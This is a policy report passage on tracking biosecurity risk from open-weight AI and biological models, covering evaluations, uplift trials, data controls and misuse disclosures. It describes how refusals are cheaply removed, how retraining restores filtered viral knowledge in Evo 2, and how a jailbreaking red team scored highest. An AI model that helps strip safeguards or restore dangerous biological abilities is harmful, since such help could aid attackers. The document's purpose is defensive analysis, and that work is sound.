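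The strongest open models have not always had even this much public testing. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together within days of its launch in July 2026. The title of their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), indicates that they concentrated on cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but beat GLM-5.2. The assessment has no equivalent comparison for biology, so a biosecurity official would have learned that a new model had taken the lead among open models, but not whether it also led in biology.

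There is more evidence about the best models overall, most of which are closed. In its trends report, UK AISI says models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory problems. If open models trail by well under a year, some have probably reached that level or will soon. Guerra nonetheless told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although abilities in biology were advancing very fast (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

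### Testing the model an attacker would use

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the American models with their trained refusals in place, although it switched off the American models' outer filters when it measured ability. It did not test versions of any model with the refusals removed, and it described its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

A test of the released version can therefore badly understate what a model can do. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 sensitive questions, answers 30 correctly and gets 10 wrong. It scores 30%. If somebody removes the refusals and the model answers the other 60 questions as accurately as the first 40, it scores 75%, although its knowledge hasn't changed. A government that had set its trigger at 50% would have missed this model by testing only the released version.

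Removing refusals also costs little. Casper and colleagues say that tampering may cost only tens of dollars. The House committees' figure of $4,400 for one leading Chinese model is much higher, perhaps because that model was larger, but one determined person could still afford it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to alter a model this way. Biosecurity officials worry about people who have both, or who can download a copy that someone else has altered.

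An attacker can also train the model further to improve its performance in a particular subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious retraining. Testing this is harder than removing refusals, because testers have to guess how much effort an attacker would make and then match it.

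Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained version still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from that spring, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open models of the time. OpenAI had an interest in this outcome because it wanted to release the model, and its own staff decided how hard to try. But comparing a deliberately retrained model with existing ones is the right test, and a government could copy the design.

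Few other developers have done the same. Casper and colleagues identified gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of evaluation suited to open-weight models and checks 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Governments that want to know what an altered model can do will usually have to test it themselves, on secure machines so that the altered copy doesn't spread.

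### Can developers make tampering harder?

Guerra called tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal, but said it was unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them. Researchers have mainly tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and training the finished model in a way that makes later alterations less effective.

The evidence for filtering is the stronger of the two. Models pick up most of their knowledge during their first, largest round of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. In one of the successful filtering experiments mentioned earlier, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing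 power needed to train the model and did not noticeably weaken other abilities.

However, the filter also threw out many harmless documents, because O'Brien and colleagues accepted mistakes to make it faster. The models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore offers less protection against a well-informed user than against a novice who depends on the model's own knowledge. A larger model may also need stricter filtering, because it can learn a subject from fewer examples. Nobody knows how well these results would apply to a model the size of Kimi K3.

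Casper and colleagues suggest that details of the method may explain why filtering failed on gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Research so far suggests that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a narrow topic. In biology, however, a broader filter makes the model less useful to doctors and legitimate researchers. A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless material that passed the filter.

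The evidence for tamper-resistant training and "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, is weaker. Like other safeguards in released weights, they can only raise the cost of an attack. A defence that made a $50 alteration a hundred times more expensive would raise its cost to $5,000, which would deter many casual users but few serious groups. As AI systems get better at programming, attackers will also need less expertise to attempt the alteration.

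Testers can also wrongly conclude that erasure has worked. They often check with WMDP, a benchmark that covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower score is only a proxy, not proof that the knowledge is gone. The model may have stopped answering these questions but retained the knowledge to answer others.

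These methods are still worth using. Filtering is inexpensive and would help most against novices, the largest group of possible attackers. But only the developer can filter the data, and only before release. A monitoring team should record whether a developer claims to have done so, and test an altered copy of the model in either case.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests grade a model's answers to questions. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, equipment and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong, so someone with perfect written instructions may still fail. UK AISI's troubleshooting tests are closer to practical work than multiple-choice questions are, but the model is still advising an imagined scientist. Only trials with human participants can show how much people gain from a model's advice.

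Scores can also be too high. If questions from a public benchmark, or close copies of them, are in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Whether a model refuses a request is also a poor guide to whether it could carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, on which a language model's refusals did little to predict how risky the protein sequences it produced were.

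Testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used wording that Z.ai had recommended for the answers, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. If such wording matters in mathematics, where everyone agrees on the right answer, it may well matter in biology. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and computing budgets. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

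On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a user could run DeepSeek about 44 times for the price of one Claude run. Tests that give both models the same number of attempts therefore understate what someone on a fixed budget could do with the cheaper model, at least on tasks where the user can recognise a good answer. In biology, recognising a good answer may take an expert, so the extra attempts would help a novice less.

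Officials outside the testing body may never see the results. CAISI is right to keep its biology questions private, because publishing them would give attackers a list of what to ask and let developers train on the answers. But results can also be delayed for worse reasons. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 faster, 31 days after the model's release, but even that is a quarter of a four-month lag between closed and open models.

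Much of this secrecy is unnecessary for planning. CAISI could run its private biology tests on altered copies of each leading open model and announce only which closed model the open one matched and when that closed model was released. Health agencies and DNA suppliers could then plan around how far open models trail closed ones in biology, without CAISI revealing any test questions or answers.

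## Why AI models trained on biological data need a separate watch

A biological AI model learns natural patterns from large collections of DNA or protein sequences. Scientists can use it to predict what a change in a gene will do, or to propose a new sequence. AlphaFold 2, a well-known example, predicts the structure of proteins. Most of these models cannot hold a conversation, so the question-and-answer tests that CAISI and UK AISI run on language models cannot be used to assess them.

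Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database in which around half the entries are models for designing proteins and small drug-like molecules. Another 13% are for modifying genes, and about 13% are general-purpose models, including both leading language models and broad biological ones such as ESM3 and Evo 2. Fewer models predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, but these matter a great deal for biosecurity.

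### Who makes these models and who can use them

A handful of technology companies make the leading language models. Halstead writes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that leading biological models are cheaper to develop and come from research groups in many institutions and countries. Biomedical scientists have strong norms of sharing their work, and Halstead says anyone can download the vast majority of the best models.

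Evo 2 is typical in this respect, though unusually large. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities and released it openly in February 2025. The institute's update a year later, *Evo 2*, reports over 100,000 downloads of the model from Hugging Face and more than 48,000 of its training data. These counts have the same faults as the language-model counts discussed earlier, but they show that nobody could now withdraw the model or its data.

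Downloading a biological model is much easier than using it well. Halstead thinks novices are unlikely to succeed, because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. In his view, fewer people could misuse a biological model than a chatbot, but each of them might do more harm. A chatbot might pass existing knowledge to people who lack it, while some biological models might help experts design something worse than any known pathogen.

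That division may not last. A general-purpose AI system could take a request in plain language, choose and run the right biological model, and explain the result. Halstead, writing while President Biden's 2023 order was still in force, judged such systems too immature to empower a novice. By July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) described biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. If an AI agent learns to operate Evo 2 for a beginner, the risk from Evo 2 changes even though its weights stay the same. Officials therefore have to reassess old biological models when language models improve.

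### Too small for the thresholds

The first Evo model, released in early 2024, has 7 billion weights. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* pointed out in March 2024 that this was too few for Biden's order to cover it. Evo shows why NTIA warned against relying on size. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes a similar problem outside biology, where people make sexual abuse images of children with open models well below 10 billion weights.

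Thresholds based on training computation have the same weakness. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Halstead found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it, and thought the reporting duty might apply to just one of them. He knew of no biological model that reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Take an invented biological model with 500 million weights, trained on 1 trillion fragments of sequence. The estimate used earlier for LLaMA gives:

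**6 × 500 million × 1 trillion = 3 × 10²¹**

That is about 1/33 of the order's biological threshold and 1/3,300 of the EU's general one.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Halstead argues that biological models differ so much from one another that computation is a less reliable measure of their risk than it is for language models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, found in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that purpose-built tools still outperformed large biological models on specific tasks. A strict size limit could therefore catch a broad model that is mediocre at a dangerous task and miss a small, specialised model that is good at it. A very low limit would catch both, along with a lot of harmless research software.

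### What the Global Risk Index found

If size doesn't identify the models that matter, someone has to examine what each model can do. Testers can safely ask a chatbot for dangerous knowledge that experts already have, because they only need to check its answers. But testing whether a design model can produce a new and worse virus might generate the design for one, and confirming the result could require making the virus. Halstead therefore recommends that governments regularly review the published literature for evidence of dangerous abilities. Smith, Rose and colleagues gave British ministers the same advice in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR).

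CLTR and RAND Europe carried out a review of this kind in 2025, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. "Tools" is slightly broader than "models", since it includes software that plans or automates experiments. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories, searched for tools in each, and found 1,131. From these it chose 57 to represent the state of the art. It recorded when and where each of the 57 appeared and which steps towards harm it might assist. The team then combined ratings of each tool's maturity, availability and abilities relevant to misuse into a single score.

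Thirteen of the 57 tools scored Red, the level at which the team recommended action. Another 15 scored Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that several of the Red tools could predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) were open source.

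The 13 Red tools are 23% of a group that the team picked for being advanced, so they don't show that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. Nobody scored the other 1,074. The dangerous share of those is probably much lower, although the team may have wrongly passed over a few. The open-source figure also needs care. Availability counts towards the score, so open release may have raised it for some tools. And if Halstead is right that the vast majority of leading tools are open, the Red ones may be no more open than the rest.

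The team chose to screen many tools quickly and leave detailed assessment of the worst for later, so a Red score is a reason to investigate a tool but does not show that anyone could build a weapon with it. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues observe in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name its finalists, so outsiders also have little chance to check the scores. That is a drawback, but a public ranking of the most dangerous tools would be worse, because readers could easily find the download links.

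*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post on that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard. One country's rules would reach only some of the developers, since the 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

The usual safeguard for an open biological model is to leave sensitive data out of its training. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. They did the same for Evo 2, and the developers of ESM3 removed viral data from its open version. This made each model worse at tasks involving the missing viruses. Arc also tried to get Evo 2 to produce proteins from dangerous viruses, and reported that the results were "effectively random".

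But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on data the developer left out. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This case was not alarming, because these viruses are not known to cause disease and gene therapists use their shells to deliver treatments. The centre also gave no measure of how well the altered model performed. Still, the case shows how quickly an outsider can reverse a developer's decision to exclude data, even for legitimate reasons.

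Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured how much ability a model regains through further training. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans, and a second copy on genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. The second copy was a control, to show whether any improvement came from the human-virus data or from extra training on viruses in general.

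The first measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left when the model predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores about 4, and lower scores are better. On 12 human-infecting viruses that no version had trained on, the original model had a median score of 3.83, the control 3.73 and the copy trained on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the control and that copy was not statistically significant. The copy scored 2.16 on the genomes it had trained on. Much of what it learned was therefore probably specific to those genomes.

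In the second test, Black and colleagues asked whether the models could tell which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. Guessing between one mutation that helps and one that doesn't would be right half the time, and the original model and the control did no better. The copy trained on human viruses would be right about 59% of the time, and an existing specialised tool about 80%.

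So people can partly undo the safeguard of leaving data out, but the retrained model was still poor at this task. Its marginal risk for this task looks small, since anyone able to retrain Evo 2 could presumably use the better specialised tool instead. But Black and colleagues argue that one retrained general model might serve for many tasks they did not test. They add that they may have underestimated the model, because a shortage of computing power limited them to much shorter stretches of DNA than Evo 2 can normally handle, and because they tested only its predictions, not the sequences it can generate. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise calls the value of filtering unclear against people determined to retrain a model.

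### Sorting pathogen data into tiers

If a model's dangerous abilities depend on certain data, governments could try to control the data instead. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). They support the proposal with the Evo 2 experiment, which several of them worked on, and with the evidence that Evo 2 and ESM3 did worse without viral data.

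| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to all |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals and for spread between species | Users must prove their identity |
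| 3 | Harmful traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure facility |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening beforehand, and the strictest monitoring |

The secure facilities would be "trusted research environments" like OpenSAFELY in England, which health researchers already use to study patient records. Scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that a reviewer has checked. For the most hazardous data, they could train a model inside the facility but not remove its weights.

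Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Their proposal also tries to address researchers' frustrations with such systems. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and applicants have little chance of appeal. The board would have to meet guaranteed deadlines and let scientists appeal to a neutral body. It would also lift restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

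Controlling data is attractive mainly because the data is hard to produce. Anyone can copy a model, and many people can afford to retrain one, but producing good data on how viruses behave takes a laboratory, money and expertise. Requests for the data could also serve as a leading indicator, because people need the data before they can train a model on it, whereas downloads can be counted only after the model is released. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if the data needed for dangerous retraining were secure, developers could release models openly with less worry.

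However, the proposal covers only newly created data. Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on sequences that were already public, so these controls would not have stopped them. The proposal also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, and not just their sequences, to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, the tiers will need to be redrawn and public data will matter more. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or laboratories there would publish the data.

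Watching data is a poor substitute for watching models today because so much data and so many models are already public. It could become the better method for the next generation of models if the most hazardous measurements do not yet exist or have not yet spread. The Belfer Center at Harvard attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, which is a good argument against watching only one of them.

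A third option is to control access to the models. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* presents a framework in which developers match access to a model's level of risk and check that users are legitimate. This could work well for new models that developers run on their own servers, but it comes too late for Evo 2, which anyone can already download.

### Objections from science and from the laboratory

Researchers have good reasons to resist these controls. Open models let small laboratories use tools they could never build, and let others find mistakes in those tools. Outsiders have applied Evo 2 to the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals, uses that a committee approving projects in advance might never have thought of. Black and colleagues accept that weakening a model's ability to model viruses may also slow vaccine design, where speed matters most in an epidemic. Secure facilities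 with enough computing power to train AI would be expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues think Congress would have to pay for one so that small laboratories could comply.

These are strong objections to broad restrictions, but much weaker objections to a register that only records what developers have published, or to controls on a narrow band of new data. Officials could still gradually widen the definition of "concerning", so the right of appeal matters.

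Another objection is that a computer-generated design is a long way from a working virus. In the best-known success so far, Arc's researchers used Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, or about 6%. The viruses were simple, with just 11 genes, and skilled scientists had to make and test them to find out which worked. Predicting disease in a whole animal or person is much harder. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a blog post on a National Academies report, describes current models as limited in their ability to model how pathogens cause disease. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's spring survey found that broad biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations, especially in cases unlike their training data.

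Laboratory work therefore remains a serious barrier. This is the best reason not to treat the Red tools as an emergency, though it is a weaker reason to ignore them. Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already build viruses from scratch without AI, and they might lack only a better design. The Johns Hopkins centre also expected practical barriers to fall as machines took over more laboratory work, some of which customers can already buy remotely. Officials need to watch that trend alongside the models, much as they would watch suppliers' screening of DNA orders.

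### What a register would record

A government that wanted to track biological models could start with a simple register, parts of which already exist. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* records whether each tool has open weights or open code, whether users must pay, and whether anyone verifies their identity. The Global Risk Index adds the tools' abilities and maturity. Evidence from Evo and Evo 2 suggests further entries.

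| Entry | Why officials would need it |
|---|---|
| Maker, country and release date | To know whom to contact and how quickly the field is moving |
| Category and published abilities | To find the few tools that need a closer look |
| Weights, code, price and identity checks | To judge who can obtain the tool, and whether anyone could still withdraw it |
| Data the developer left out, and who checked | To avoid relying on an untested claim |
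| Parent model and known derivatives | To notice when somebody has put the missing data back |
| Skills needed, and whether an AI agent can run the tool | To see when it comes within reach of less expert users |
| Date and basis of the last assessment | To tell a laboratory result from a guess based on a paper |

Model size could go in as well, as a description and not as a condition for entry.

The register would go out of date quickly. Most of the Index's 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If about half of the leading tools at any time are less than 18 months old, and they arrive at a steady rate, then a register would be missing about a third of them after a year without updates, a sixth after six months, and a twelfth after three. Neither Halstead nor Smith and colleagues set an interval for their reviews. On these figures, annual reviews would be too slow,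 and quarterly reviews of the leading tools seem a reasonable minimum, with an extra review whenever a developer releases new weights or somebody connects an old tool to a capable AI agent.

RAND hopes to review tools more often than quarterly. It is building the Risk Index Observatory, which will eventually search the web automatically for new tools and use a language model to sort them before experts review the most worrying. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools before release, though it warns that the result will not certify a tool as safe. The automatic search will help most with the volume of tools, since no team of experts could keep rereading the papers behind more than a thousand of them, but it will still miss any tool whose maker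 publishes nothing.

Governments need to test the tools at the top of the list as well as read papers about them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for secure facilities to test specialised biological models before deployment. Testing could still create new dangerous knowledge, as Halstead warns, but testers can reduce that danger by checking predictions against published results, as Black and colleagues did, or by using harmless stand-ins in the laboratory. Only 13 of the 1,131 tools are Red, so a government could do this carefully. It should keep a tool on the register even after the developer withdraws it, because other people will still have copies.

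## Whether access to a model helps people

A register can show who can get a model, and tests can show how well it answers questions. Officials also need to know how much the model adds to what people can already do, which is called uplift. Researchers have studied this by having volunteers plan an attack on paper and by having novices do harmless laboratory work. Some evidence also comes from real users and from experts' predictions.

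### Two planning exercises from 2023

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT whose 17 participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how an attacker could obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that would probably not spread today because most people have some immunity to it.

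Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 70B, then the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's own version. An outside developer had spent about $200 altering the other so that it no longer refused requests. Gopal and colleagues then spent about $20 training the altered version further on virology papers, but this made no noticeable difference.

The researchers told participants to be open about their pretended malicious purpose. This was meant to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse every dangerous request, because an existing model would do so only if the malice was obvious. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. Meta's version refused them almost every time, while the altered version nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful. Nobody collected all the information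 needed, though one came very close. The researchers were later able to get every missing piece by questioning the altered model themselves.

Participants could also search the web, but the hackathon had no group that used only a search engine. Its results therefore show how much information the refusals had withheld, but not how much either version of the model added to ordinary searching. Gopal and colleagues reply that people use models for published information all the time because it saves effort. That is true, but measuring the benefit still requires a search-only group for comparison.

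*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study for RAND, in which researchers played the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three each planned an attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

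Eight specialists in biology or security marked each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational marks (the square root of their product), because excellent logistics are of no use without a working weapon. A plan with marks of 9 and 1 would score 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
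|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 for teams without one. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The study had just four internet-only teams, though, so it could detect only a large effect. A standard calculation from the scores in the table gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore good evidence that the models of summer 2023 did not turn an unworkable plan into a workable one, but they could have helped a little.

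A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with other backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored lowest and third lowest of all 15 teams. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and scored highest, at 5.24. However, fewer experts marked its plan, which also did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs also showed that the team earned its good biology mark mainly by carefully reading published papers.

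### Why the conclusions differ

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Both can be true, because an altered model can reveal far more than the original without helping anyone write a better plan than they could with the internet alone.

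The studies also measured different things. Gopal and colleagues checked chat logs against a list of key facts, while the RAND judges scored whole plans. An attacker could have every fact on the list and still lack the money, the skill or a way to release the virus.

Refusals probably explain part of the RAND result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and several teams using it went back to Google. But teams using LLM B, which answered more readily, did no better, and some said they lost time checking its answers. Gopal's participants also wasted time on invented papers and references. So a model that no longer refuses may still be of little use if it is often wrong.

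Neither study measured the marginal risk of opening a model's weights, because neither compared an altered open-weight model with a closed one. Both results are also out of date, since anyone can now download models far better than Llama 2. The biggest gap in both studies is that neither required any laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with the practical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

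The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no laboratory protocols. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

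The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

People with models succeeded at growing cells somewhat more often than the internet group (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of several comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

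The model group also got further on tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. The steps overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the four before it, so an early advantage is counted several times. Still, getting started is an obstacle for a novice, and someone who gets most of the way through a task in eight weeks might finish it in sixteen.

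The trial is much stronger evidence than the planning exercises. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

### What "no significant difference" means here

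Hong and colleagues did not show that the models were useless, because with nine successes in total, chance could have hidden a considerable effect in either direction. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They calculated afterwards that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a change of that size would require more than 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

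Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

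The researchers carried out this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It also estimates success at one task, not at the whole sequence. But three other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar results. On this evidence, mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help and very probably did not triple their chances of success at a typical task, though someone who reads only the headline result could easily miss both points.

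### Where the models let novices down

The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but did badly at assembling DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences or materials. Novices often couldn't spot these errors, though an expert might have. People with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

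Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less highly of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. That belief is probably common among people who know models only from their test scores.

Some of these weaknesses will probably last longer than others. A model could avoid many mistakes in DNA assembly by checking its own sequences with specialised software, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer system, Biomni Lab, that makes fewer such errors. Handling cells without contaminating them takes practice, although more than half of the people without a model managed it. Officials who want early warning should therefore watch whether AI systems become reliable at choosing sequences and materials, because so many novices got stuck at that step.

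The trial used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but without their usual filters, so in that respect its conditions were close to those of an open-weight model. Based on the lag measurements described earlier, people can now download a model that is probably stronger overall than the ones in the trial. A repeat of the trial could show whether such a model would also help novices more in a laboratory.

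Such a repeat would take time. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work on 22 August 2025, and their paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. If open models lag closed ones by four months, they could have caught up with the tested models before the results were public. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

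The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately, and the DNA work was simpler than usual. These differences made success easier than it would be for an attacker, but an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might have help.

### What Anthropic saw its users doing

*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and did not claim that anyone meant harm. The users were mostly working scientists, so a trial with novices is weak evidence about whether a model helps them.

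| Case | What Anthropic observed | What it inferred or could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving virologists | A request, which its filter blocked, for help with a grant application to make a virus spread better and evade immunity. Claude later helped edit related research. | It inferred that the work had gone beyond a proposal. |
| A researcher studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, all with Anthropic's weakest models | It thought the group probably had samples of the virus, and that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help. |
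| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how viruses evade immunity in about an hour. | It did not report whether the research went ahead. |
| Two researchers redesigning toxins | Design work with mostly medical aims, and in one case a request to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | It could not tell whether anyone planned a harmful use. |

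Anthropic has good evidence of what these people asked for and how they got access, but weaker evidence of how much Claude helped them, because it had no similar researchers working without Claude to compare them with. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time, but the scientist might have written an equally good one in a week without Claude. None of the cases shows that the researchers needed Claude to achieve a laboratory result.

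The purpose of the work is also hard to judge from messages alone. Learning which genes help a virus evade immunity can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was more suspicious of the first case because a military institute was to carry out work that the application attributed to civilian researchers. The discrepancy was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the institute wanted a weapon.

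The five cases cannot show how common such use is either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. In a separate 30-day search, it found roughly 35 research efforts linked to hostile states' institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its judgements without the underlying records, and the company has a commercial interest in its conclusion that advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only to users it has verified. Even so, it said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

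The disclosure does show how quickly the trial has become dated. Anthropic wrote that its tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer say this about its current models.

### What former Boko Haram members described

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied misuse through 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They said that both of the group's main factions had used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past attacks. The tools they named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

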